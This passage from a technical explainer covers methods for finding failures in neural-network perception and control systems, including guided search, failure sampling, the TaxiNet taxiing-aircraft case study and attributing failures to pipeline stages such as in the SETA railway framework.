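| Parameters that must each lie in a particular tenth | Volume v | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | about 3 million |

The table counts only the parameters that affect the failure. If the test varies six parameters but the failure depends on four, v is still 0.0001 and 30,000 random draws are still enough. A grid with ten evenly spaced levels per parameter is certain to hit a failure region that spans a tenth of each relevant parameter's range, but it takes 10,000 runs with the four relevant parameters alone and a million with the two irrelevant ones added. Random draws are therefore usually better when the tester doesn't know which parameters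 matter.

### Predicting combined perturbations from simpler tests

TestifAI, a framework for testing neural networks (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, *TESTIFAI*, 2026), reduces the number of runs by predicting some of the results. Each perturbation has a severity level from 0 (absent) to 5, so three perturbations give 6^3 = 216 combinations. One has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two perturbations and measures the share of test images or sentences that the network still classifies correctly in each. It then predicts this share for the other 125.

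If the perturbations acted independently, the score under several at once would be the product of the scores under each. Arif and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate perturbations, and so should score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. The rule needs a correction when the network makes mistakes on clean data. One of their object detectors scored 82.2% without any perturbation. Two perturbations with no effect would each leave the score at 82.2%, but multiplication would predict 67.6% for the pair. Dividing that product by the clean score gives the correct 82.2%.

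Perturbations often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest on the measured results instead. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts the results into groups by thresholds, such as blur above level 2, and predicts the average result of the group that a new combination falls into.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running all 216 combinations for five networks, four for images and one for text. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones. That figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, which are much easier to predict. The region where all three perturbations have level 3 or above is a harder test, because none of its 27 combinations were used for training. The error in the average score there was at most 0.109, so a region with a true average of 70% could appear as 59% or 81%. The method needed 58% fewer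 network evaluations than the exhaustive test. Stopping each test once its score had settled increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% for four of the five networks.

This approach assumes that testing pairs of perturbations reveals most of what happens when three or more combine. Suppose a traffic-sign network scores 90% under every pair of darkening, blur and overexposure, but 20% under all three. The forest would predict about 90% for all three, because it can only average results from tests with two or fewer perturbations. Its prediction can never be lower than the worst average among those tests. Arif and colleagues found that adding some three-way tests to the training data improved the predictions, but they leave detecting such cases automatically to future work.

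Pairwise designs rest on a similar assumption but use their runs differently. The 25-run design changes all six parameters in every run, so a failure has many possible causes. TestifAI tests each pair with all other perturbations switched off, which isolates the cause but would take 406 tests for six perturbations. It also needs an average score for each combination, but a simulated drive gives one pass or failure, so a tester would have to repeat each combination with different starting positions or random seeds.

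### Guided search, step by step

None of the methods so far use the result of one run to choose the next. Guided search does, by treating the margin to failure as a score:

1. Draw a first batch of θ at random and run it.
2. Score every run by its signed margin m(θ), where a higher value is worse.
3. Choose the next batch from the scores, mostly near the values of θ with the highest margins.
4. Run and score the new batch, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

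If each run recorded only pass or fail instead of a margin, the search would be no better than random sampling until it found its first failure. Even a margin helps only if it rises as the disturbances get closer to the failure. For example, if a system drives perfectly in every light except one exact shade, no passing run will show which way to search for that shade.

Methods differ in how they carry out step 3. *Cross-entropy sampling* keeps a probability distribution over θ and adjusts it after every batch. Suppose the tester draws 100 values for the time of day, evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, and the aircraft strays furthest late in the day. The ten runs with the highest margins might lie between about 4:50 and 6 pm. The tester fits a new distribution to those ten, centred near 5:25 pm, draws the next 100 values from it, and repeats.

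*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model that predicts the margin at every untested θ, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then picks the θ that looks most promising for finding a failure, for example the one where the prediction plus twice the uncertainty is highest. A point with a predicted margin of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores −0.1. A point with a prediction of −0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores +0.3, so it is tested first even though its predicted margin is lower. Each choice takes some computation, which is worthwhile when a single simulation is slow. The fitted model also provides a predicted map of the failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* builds on this approach.

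An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidates. In each generation it combines the parameter values of good candidates, changes some at random, tests the offspring and keeps the best. A popular version, NSGA-II, handles several scores at once. It gives the highest rank to candidates that no other candidate beats on every score, and breaks ties by choosing the ones that differ most from their neighbours.

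Dreossi and colleagues used guided search on a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes at 15 metres. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. A tester picking scenes by hand might never have thought to vary the colour.

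When a system has several requirements, a search can use all its runs on the one that is easiest to break. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes a later addition to the same toolkit that favors scenarios where the system does badly on several measures, taking the priority of each measure into account.

### Two evolutionary searches

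*PerturbationDrive* uses a variant of NSGA-II to search over four parameters: the number of turns in the road, their average curvature, the type of perturbation and its intensity. An evolutionary algorithm works best when nearby values have similar effects, but perturbation types such as fog and zigzag lines have no natural order. To give them one, *PerturbationDrive* ranks the types by how badly they affected a reference driving model in 2,450 simulations, which covered 49 perturbations at five intensity levels on ten roads.

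*PerturbationDrive* uses a default population of 75 and runs the search for 50 generations. That makes 3,750 simulations, although the paper gives a maximum of 7,500. At 30 seconds each, the 3,750 would amount to 31 hours of driving. The search scores each run by its average and maximum distance from the lane centre, the time until failure, and an indicator of outcomes such as an unfinished route. Oddly, it tries to maximise the time until failure, which favours runs that fail late.

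It isn't clear that a search is worth the extra runs here. The ranking study already tested every combination of disturbance type and level on ten roads, in fewer runs than one default search. Any advantage of the search must come from finding roads outside those ten, and *PerturbationDrive* reports no comparison with random drawing.

Such a comparison exists for a robot that refurbishes laptops at the Danish Technological Institute. The robot uses neural networks to find the screws to remove, and a mistake can damage the laptop. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a tool that adds a soft-edged patch of colour to an image. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its centre, one for its radius, one for how gradually it fades, and three for the changes in blue, green and red. The radius is between 8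 and 80 pixels, and no colour changes by more than 48 on a scale of 255.

PROBE uses NSGA-II to minimise three quantities together. They are the network's average confidence in its correct detections, the average overlap between those detections and the true boxes, and the size of the disturbance (the share of the image affected multiplied by the relative strength of the change). For each image, it evolves 40 patches over 500 generations, which takes 20,000 evaluations. Isaku and colleagues gave random search the same budget and repeated both methods ten times. They counted the share of the resulting patches that caused a missed, misplaced, misclassified or ambiguous detection:

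| Training data of the network | PROBE | Random search | PROBE, 25 new images | Random search, 25 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

On the main set of images, PROBE's failure rates were 2.7 to 6.9 times as high, and the patches that caused failures tended to be smaller. Most rates were higher on the 25 new images, probably because the main images came from the networks' own training data.

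These percentages show that the search is better than random drawing at finding failures, and they suggest that the third network is the most robust. They don't estimate how often the robot will fail at work, because each search keeps only 40 of the 20,000 patches it evaluates, and it keeps some of those because they are faint, not because they cause failures. The rates also depend on the limit set on the colour change.

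Isaku and colleagues also applied the patches found on one network to the others. Of the patches found on the network trained with screws and other objects, 29.8% caused failures in the network trained only on black screws. Only 0.8% of the patches found on the black-screw network caused failures in the third network, but a new search found failures there at a rate of 15.2%. A tester should therefore run the search again after retraining, because the old patches may no longer cause failures while other patches still do.

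### Finding several kinds of failure

A guided search can find one failure region and then run all its remaining tests there. For example, if an aircraft strays at both 6 am and 6 pm, random differences in the first batches may shift cross-entropy sampling towards the evening, and it may never return to the morning. Dreossi and colleagues recommend unguided sampling for finding varied failures and guided sampling for finding many similar ones.

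Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, avoid this by replacing the search for the worst disturbance with random sampling from a distribution that favours failures. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extended the method to systems with cameras. In a simplified form of the later version, each disturbance gets the weight

p(θ) · exp(−d(θ)),

where p(θ) is its probability in use and d(θ) is how far the run stayed from failing, with d = 0 for every failure. Consider three conditions:

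| Condition | Probability p | Distance from failing d | Weight | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0 (fails) | 0.0100 | 70% |
| Cloudy noon | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0034 | 23% |
| Smoke | 0.001 | 0 (fails) | 0.0010 | 7% |

A search for the most likely failure would return only the low sun. Sampling also returns smoke, in proportion to its probability, along with some passing runs. The score needs a sensible scale, because almost every passing run would keep its full weight if the tester measured d in kilometres instead of metres. The 2023 version multiplies p by exp(J) instead, where J measures how badly the run went. A failure that is a tenth as probable as another then appears equally often if its J is 2.3 higher.

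To draw the samples, the software starts at some θ and proposes a small random change. If the new θ has a higher weight, the software moves there. If the weight is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Over many steps, this method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, visits each θ in proportion to its weight. The sequence of visited values is called a chain. A chain can get stuck when failure regions lie far apart, because it has to cross a wide area of low weight to get from one to another. Dawson and Fan therefore run many chains in parallel. They can also begin with weights that hardly favour failures and strengthen the preference gradually, so that the chains have time to spread out before it becomes strong.

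The two papers also use the failures to repair the system, alternating between finding new failures and making new repairs. This indirectly tests how varied the failures are. Dawson and Fan repaired each design against the failures a method had predicted, then ran it on 100,000 random disturbances. On drone formations and power grids, repairs based on gradient-based search or on training with random disturbances appeared to remove every predicted failure, but many of the random runs still had bad outcomes. Only the sampling method predicted the worst cases accurately. Neither comparison measures how many distinct kinds of failure each method found, so the claim of greater variety has less direct support than the claim of better repairs.

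Dawson and colleagues also tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car with a depth camera. Failures predicted in simulation occurred on the real car, and the repaired controller failed a fifth as often as the original. That comparison used only 20 random disturbances, too few for a precise ratio.

Sampling can handle many more parameters than a grid. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* points out that looking for a sequence of disturbances is much harder than looking for a single one. A wind speed that changes every second for 30 seconds adds 30 parameters, and the drone simulations used 1,280 to describe the wind. The fastest version of the sampler handles this many by calculating the derivative of the cost function with respect to each parameter, which requires a simulator built for the purpose. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own, because standard driving simulators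 such as CARLA don't provide these derivatives. A slower version works with any simulator.

Another way to keep the failures varied is to reward novelty directly. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests neural networks that turn camera images into electrical pulses for artificial vision implants. The networks must respect limits on quantities such as the charge per electrode and the total current, so each output can be scored by how far it falls within or beyond each limit. The software repeatedly alters an image, records any output that exceeds a limit, and uses the altered image as a new starting point only if it increases coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have explored. Of the 11 strategies compared, two that measured coverage by the outputs and their violations found the most unsafe outputs and the greatest variety.

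### What the results of each method permit

The methods differ in how well they supply the three products that a tester may want:

| Method | Examples of failure | Map of the parameter space | Unbiased failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Yes | Yes, at the chosen levels | No, unless the levels cover every condition and the tester weights them by probability |
| Pairwise design | Yes, mainly those with one or two causes | No, too few points | No |
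| Random draws | Yes, if the region isn't too small | Rough, better with more runs | Yes, for the test distribution |
| Halton sequence | Yes, if the region isn't too small | More even than random draws | An estimate, but the usual confidence bounds don't apply |
| TestifAI | Only among the tests it runs | Predicted, as average scores | No |
| Guided search | Yes, often with far fewer runs | Detailed near the failures, poor elsewhere | No, because it selects for failure |
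| Sampling of failures | Yes, of several kinds | Mainly of the likely failure regions | No, since the weights are only relative |

Importance sampling, which corrects for a known preference in the draws, can recover a rate from some of the methods marked "No".

A report of failures should always name the method that chose the runs, because the same count can mean different things depending on the method. Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations. The caption of their plot describes the 1,000 settings as random samples, but the main text says the network's reward guided the sampling. If the settings were random, 3.8% is a fair estimate of the failure rate over the ranges tested, but if the search was steered towards failures, the true rate is probably lower.

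A list of failing runs is also less useful than a description of what they share. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, criticizes sampling methods on this point and offers an algorithm that looks for a logical rule describing disturbances that cause failure. For an aircraft, such a rule might be "the sun is low and the aircraft starts more than a metre to the left". The tester can check the rule with a small grid around its edges, which takes few runs because the rule involves only two parameters.

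Testers often need both a failure rate and examples of severe failures, so they can split their test runs between random draws and a guided search. The random draws estimate the failure rate and show where in the parameter space the system looks weak. The guided search can start from those runs and look for worse failures, as long as the tester stores its results separately and leaves them out of the failure rate.

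## A full case: a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft

In 2020, researchers from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley, tested TaxiNet on random inputs, diagnosed its failures and retrained it. Boeing had developed the system for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, and Fremont and colleagues call it a simple prototype, not intended for deployment. Boeing gave the Berkeley testers a trained network without telling them which images it had learned from, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps. The testers learned the training details only after drawing their first conclusions. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. All the published numbers come from these repeated experiments.

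### The requirement and the six parameters

TaxiNet's controller steers by the network's two estimates, the offset from the centreline and the heading error (the angle to the line). Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering rule for a later version of the system:

steering angle = −0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error,

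with the offset in metres and the heading error in degrees. The rule shows how a wrong estimate moves the aircraft. Suppose the network places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right in every picture. The controller keeps correcting until the estimated offset is zero, and by then the aircraft is 2 metres to the left of the line. A constant heading error of 3 degrees has a similar effect, because the aircraft settles 0.44 × 3 / 0.74, or about 1.8 metres, from the line. Errors that change sign from one picture to the next largely cancel out.

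Many of the tests started the aircraft outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres from the centreline, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement for them. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. With y(t) again as the distance from the line, the signed margin becomes

m(θ) = max |y(t)| − 1.5, taken over t from 10 to 30 seconds.

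The testers drew six parameters at random for each run:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m to either side |
| Starting position along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting angle to the centreline | up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

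Within each range, every value was equally likely, except that rainy runs used only the cloud types that can produce rain. The rain range had a lower limit because the flight simulator, X-Plane, seemed to draw no rain below about 25%. The limits on the starting position and angle ensured that the aircraft could always reach the line in 10 seconds. The testers had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it after finding that its effect was negligible.

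### What 4,000 random runs revealed

Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 runs. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. With so many independent runs, chance would rarely shift the 9.1% by more than a percentage point. But these figures don't estimate how TaxiNet would perform at an airport, because aircraft there don't usually start 8 metres from the line and 30 degrees off course.

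To find out why runs failed, the testers plotted every run's margin against one parameter at a time, with a line for the median. The time-of-day plot showed that TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. The testers attributed the early-morning failures to dim light.

The plot against position was nearly flat except for starts between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. From there the aircraft veered off the runway, with a median deviation around 30 metres beyond the limit. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images both the centreline and the edge markings are obscured at the crossing. This stretch contains 7.5% of the starting positions, so it could account for most of the 9.1% of runs that left the runway. An aircraft taxiing the full length would meet the intersection every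 time, so its risk of leaving the runway would be higher than 9.1%.

The effect of clouds depended on the hour. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the clouds. A plot against cloud type alone would have averaged the two effects. The testers found the pattern by drawing a separate time-of-day curve for each type of cloud.

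Some runs failed even at favourable times and positions. Fremont and colleagues traced several of these failures to the aircraft starting at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

### Tracing the afternoon failures to shadows

The failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain than those in dim light, because between 2 and 3 pm without clouds the runway is bright and its markings are easy to see. TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest hour, so the brightness itself didn't explain the failures. When Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, so if the shadow caused the errors, TaxiNet would do badly on clear afternoons and better on cloudy ones, as it did.

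The sun's height and direction also change between noon and 3 pm, so the testers had to isolate the shadow's effect. They fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. They ran this sweep once with X-Plane's shadow rendering on and once with it off. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon with shadows on, and turning them off eliminated the fluctuations.

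The two sweeps differed only in the shadows, so the shadows must have caused the fluctuations. The switch removed every shadow in the scene, but the aircraft's own shadow is the most likely cause, because the fluctuations occurred while that shadow was crossing the picture.

The shadow appeared in the tests only because the simulator computed it from the time and the weather; none of the six parameters describes a shadow. A filter that brightens or darkens the image would not have revealed this failure.

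A warning such as "unreliable from 2 to 3 pm" would not carry over to other airports. Later studies place TaxiNet at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, on runway 04, which points roughly north-east. On a clear afternoon the sun is in the south-west, behind the aircraft, so the aircraft's shadow falls ahead of it, into the camera's view. If Fremont and colleagues used the same runway, an aircraft taxiing in the opposite direction would probably have its shadow ahead of it in the morning. An engineer who knows the shadow is the cause can work out the dangerous hours for any runway.

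### Replacing the network's estimates with the truth

Either the network or the controller could have caused a failing run. To find out which, Fremont and colleagues reran the failing tests, giving the controller the true offset and heading error instead of the network's estimates. Every rerun met the requirement.

The controller could therefore recover from all of these starting conditions when it had correct information, so wrong estimates had caused every failure. From this, the engineers knew to retrain the network and leave the controller alone. The result also ruled out impossible tests, such as a start too far from the line for the aircraft to reach it in 10 seconds.

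The substitution removes all of the network's error at once, so it can't show how accurate the network has to be. A controller that averaged its inputs over several seconds might also have tolerated some of the wrong estimates.

### Retraining, and the failure that survived it

For the first repair, Fremont and colleagues drew new conditions from the same six parameters, took one picture in each, and trained a new network on these pictures. They did this once with random draws and once with a Halton sequence. Both training sets were the same size as the original, so any improvement came from different images, not more of them. They trained a third network on a set with extra pictures of the places where failures remained.

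| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new random and Halton images removed TaxiNet's failures linked to the time of day and the type of cloud. The difference between 82% and 83% is small enough to be chance. The difference between 3.9% and 0.6% is too large to come from the choice of test runs, but with only one network of each kind, it may reflect luck in training as much as the more even spread of images.

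Both networks still had trouble at the intersection. The Halton network mostly failed there by straying too far from the line while still on the runway. It left the runway in only 0.6% of all runs, so even if all of those runs started near the intersection, the aircraft stayed on the runway in at least 92% of the runs that started there.

For the third network, the testers raised the share of training pictures taken between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The other 1,200 metres of runway supplied 15% of the pictures, down from 60%. Near the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the line. Over the rest of the runway, the third network did worse than the first two retrained ones, even though its overall score was higher. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger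 training sets might be necessary.

They also tried to improve the random-draw network, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, by training it further on a set with 20% more images. Adding general images raised the score to 85%. Adding images from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had learned from the failures left it at 82%. Adding images of the intersection, where the system was known to fail, lowered it to 73%. A team that retested only at the intersection could have missed this overall decline.

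The cross-entropy sampling was more useful for locating the remaining failures. After about 1,200 runs on the random-draw network, 79% of the sampling's draws fell between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400, and 5% in the first 200 metres. The plots showed the worst performance in these same places, so engineers could have used the search instead of the plots to decide where to focus the retraining.

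Even the best network failed 14% of the time, which Fremont and colleagues say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The test may also overstate how well the retrained networks perform, because their training images came from the same ranges of conditions as the test runs.

### What the simulator, the runway and the parameters left out

Every picture in the study came from X-Plane. A real camera adds noise, dirt and glare, and real runways have worn paint and patches of repair, so the network might fail in other places on real images. There is no figure for how well TaxiNet's simulated failures predict real ones, but a study of a self-driving car gives some idea. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, then repeated selected cases on a test track with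 a dummy. Of the repeated cases, 62.5% of those unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those safe in simulation remained safe.

Tests on recorded images don't need a simulator, but they don't test how the aircraft moves. For example, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) checked an Airbus network on images from real flights, but assessed each image separately.

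The study also used only one runway. The testers found the intersection because this runway happens to have one within the 2,000 metres they tested. They could learn nothing about curved taxiways, different markings or snow at the edges.

People chose the six parameters, and their choices excluded night, light rain and wind. Chance played some part in what the tests could find. If the testers had fixed the time at noon, as someone interested mainly in weather might have done, they would have missed the dim mornings and the shadow.

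### Failures that later tests found

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested TaxiNet in X-Plane at night as well as in the morning. They counted a run as a failure only if the aircraft left the runway, whose edges were 10 metres from the centreline. They used 101 values each for the sideways position, the heading and the position along a 150-metre stretch, which gave about a million combinations. For each combination, they rendered one image and recorded the resulting steering command. They then worked backwards from the edges of the runway to find every starting point from which these commands would lead the aircraft off it. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a full run from every point would have taken 67.5 days.

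Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with an ideal network that always gives the true position. If a starting point was unsafe only with the real network, the network's errors were the cause. This extends the substitution test from a list of failed runs to a map of all starting points. The map showed that the aircraft was more likely to leave the runway if it started to the right of the centreline. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees less of the runway from there.

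In the morning, the aircraft also ran off the runway when it started from some points about 110 metres along, because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on at 9 pm, when the marking was too dark to see. But near 190 metres, darkness hid the centreline, and an aircraft that started near the left edge ran off the runway at night but not in the morning.

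A random search needed 145 runs on average to hit the marking failure once. If that search covered the same 150 metres, the failure would turn up about twice in 4,000 runs spread over 2,000 metres. Two such runs would have been hard to notice among the roughly 1,800 failures in the first sweep by Fremont and colleagues. Plotting failures against one parameter at a time reveals common failures, but is unlikely to reveal one that requires a particular combination of place, side, heading and time of day.

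### Proofs for a smaller network

Much of the later work uses a smaller network related to TaxiNet that is easier to analyse. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reduced each picture to 8 × 16 pixels and trained a network with 32 hidden units. An industrial taxiing network described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

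For a formal proof, Katz and colleagues trained an image generator to draw the runway for any given offset and heading, and joined it to the small network. Two extra inputs with no fixed physical meaning let the generator vary details such as how visible the centreline's dashes are. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position on it, provided that it starts at a reasonably small angle. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of the runway's direction settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards.

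The generator's 10,000 training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway starting about 300 metres along, so the guarantee covers neither the side marking near 110 metres nor an intersection near 1,450 metres. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. A perturbation can also change the outcome within the same stretch. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres from the line at an angle of 10 degrees. After 100 metres, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the line was below 90%.

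The more recent *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* improved the generator by replacing its two unexplained inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, so that researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. The new generator's taxiing images scored 0.904 for structural similarity to X-Plane frames kept out of training, where 1 means identical structure. A generator of the same size from Katz and colleagues scored 0.849. The work has not yet produced a new proof for the taxiing aircraft, and the new generator's training images are also simulated. The combined generator and network from Katz and colleagues has become a test problem for verification tools in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

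### Protection during operation and tests on real aircraft

Other researchers accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and try to limit the damage while the aircraft is moving. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) divides the aircraft's possible offsets and headings into 15 states. The network outputs a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A safety filter then allows an action (turning left, turning right or going straight) only if it is safe for every state in the set.

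A higher probability requires larger sets, so the filter more often finds no action that is safe for every member of the set, and the system gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues compared this filter with a simpler one that trusts the network's single best estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, the system left the taxiway less often than with the simpler filter but completed fewer runs, mainly because it got stuck. At 95%, it left the taxiway less often and completed more runs. The camera images came from a small wheeled robot in a simulator, which stood in for the aircraft.

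Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on real aircraft. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations of a machine-learning system on a Cessna Caravan, in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on what regulators should require of such systems. These tests may not use a network descended from TaxiNet. Michael Klein, Boeing's test coordinator, calls a first set of taxi tests a step towards trials in a more realistic and complex airport environment (Boeing, 2025).

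## Finding the stage that caused a failure

TaxiNet has only two stages, so engineers could find the faulty one by giving the controller the aircraft's true position. Finding the faulty stage is harder in systems that have more stages, or stages whose correct output nobody knows.

### What can happen to an error between stages

An error in one stage doesn't always change what a later stage does. Suppose a car brakes when it estimates that an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. If the obstacle is 50 metres away and the detector reports 45, the brake stays off, as it should. The same 5-metre error would cause needless braking if the obstacle were 22 metres away.

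A later stage can also amplify an error. Suppose it calculates the closing speed from two distance estimates made a tenth of a second apart. If one estimate is wrong by half a metre, the speed is wrong by

0.5 m / 0.1 s = 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

A component test that tolerates errors of up to one metre would pass the distance estimate, but the error in speed could make the car brake hard for no reason.

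Finally, an error can change which later stages run. In the railway vision system that Chowdhury and D'Souza tested, an object detector passes certain objects to one of five classifiers. If the detector misses a speed sign, the classifier that reads the limit never runs, so the speed limit is missing from the record rather than recorded incorrectly.

### Why the first stage to deviate may not be the cause

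Comparing a perturbed run with an unperturbed one shows which stage first breaks its metamorphic relation. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that an earlier stage may still have caused the failure, because a relation never covers everything that the next stage needs. Suppose fog slightly shifts the detector's box around a speed sign. The box still overlaps the original by 0.92, which satisfies the required 0.9, but it now cuts off part of a digit and the classifier misreads the sign. The first recorded violation is the classifier's, although it might have read the sign correctly from a well-placed box.

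Raising the threshold instead makes the test flag many harmless shifts and attribute the failure to the detector even when the fog alone would have made the classifier misread the sign.

Without a reference run, the tester can compare stages with each other. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies this approach while a vehicle is driving, when the right answers aren't available. It distinguishes fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. If a LiDAR detector and a camera detector report different obstacles, at least one is probably wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If both miss the same pedestrian, the comparison doesn't detect the fault.

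Additional checks can narrow down the fault. In one example from Antonante and colleagues, a fusion stage combines the obstacles from the LiDAR and camera detectors into a single list. One check compares the LiDAR's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the fused list. If both checks fail, a fault in the camera's output alone would explain the results. If the camera's output were correct, the LiDAR's output and the fused list would both have to be wrong. One type of algorithm they provide chooses the smallest set of faults that fits the results, which here is the single fault in the camera's output.

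This reasoning can fail when an error spreads. If the camera detector reports an obstacle that isn't there and the fusion stage copies it, the camera's output and the fused list agree. Only the check between the LiDAR and the camera fails, so the smallest explanation is a fault in the LiDAR. Engineers can give the framework the probability that one fault causes another, which can correct the conclusion if those probabilities are accurate.

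### Scoring every stage against a reference run

SETA, the framework by Chowdhury and D'Souza, counts violations over many runs instead of judging each failure by itself:

1. Run the system on an original input and record which stages ran, with their inputs and outputs. This record is the reference trace.
2. Perturb the input, run the system again under otherwise identical conditions, and record the perturbed trace.
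3. Align the two traces, so that each stage's output in one stands beside the same stage's output in the other.
4. Give each stage i a score S_i, which is 1 if the stage satisfies all its metamorphic relations and 0 if it breaks any of them.
5. Multiply the scores of all stages. If the product is 0, count the run as a system failure.
6. After all the runs, calculate each stage's failure contribution, FC_i, which is the share of failed runs in which stage i broke a relation.
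7. Divide each contribution by the sum of all contributions to get the normalised weight α_i = FC_i / (FC_1 + … + FC_m), where m is the number of stages.

For example, suppose that a detector finds speed signs, a classifier reads them, and a controller sets the speed. Ten perturbed runs count as failures, with these violations:

| Number of runs | Detector | Classifier | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
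| 4 | violation | violation | violation |
| 2 | none | violation | violation |
| 3 | none | violation | none |
| 1 | violation | none | none |
| **Violations in all 10 runs** | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| **Failure contribution FC** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Weight α** | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 2.0, so each stage's weight is half its contribution. The classifier has the highest weight, so an engineer might repair it first.

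That could be the wrong choice. The controller went wrong in only six runs, and in four of these the detector had already gone wrong. If the classifier reads every well-placed sign correctly in those four runs, repairing the detector would prevent four of the six wrong speeds. Repairing the classifier would prevent only two if it still received the detector's bad boxes. The weights don't reflect this difference because they measure only how often each stage broke a relation, not which errors caused others.

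The example also shows that SETA can count a run as a "system failure" even if the run would pass a system test. In four of the ten runs, the controller set the right speed despite the error. SETA still counts these runs as failures because a single violation at any stage makes the product zero. A tester who cares about the vehicle's behaviour could calculate the contributions using only the runs that violate the final requirement.

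Another problem arises when different stages run in the two traces, because the published algorithm adds an extra point to any stage that ran in only one of them. Suppose fog makes the railway detector miss a speed sign, which the detector's relations allow. If the run counts as a failure, the speed-sign classifier gets the extra point, even though it received no sign to read in the foggy run.

### What the railway test found

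Chowdhury and D'Souza applied 15 corruption types adapted from ImageNet-C to pictures taken from the front of trains. They report weights for ten of them, and the detector had the highest weight under all ten. Under fog, for example, its weight was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier.

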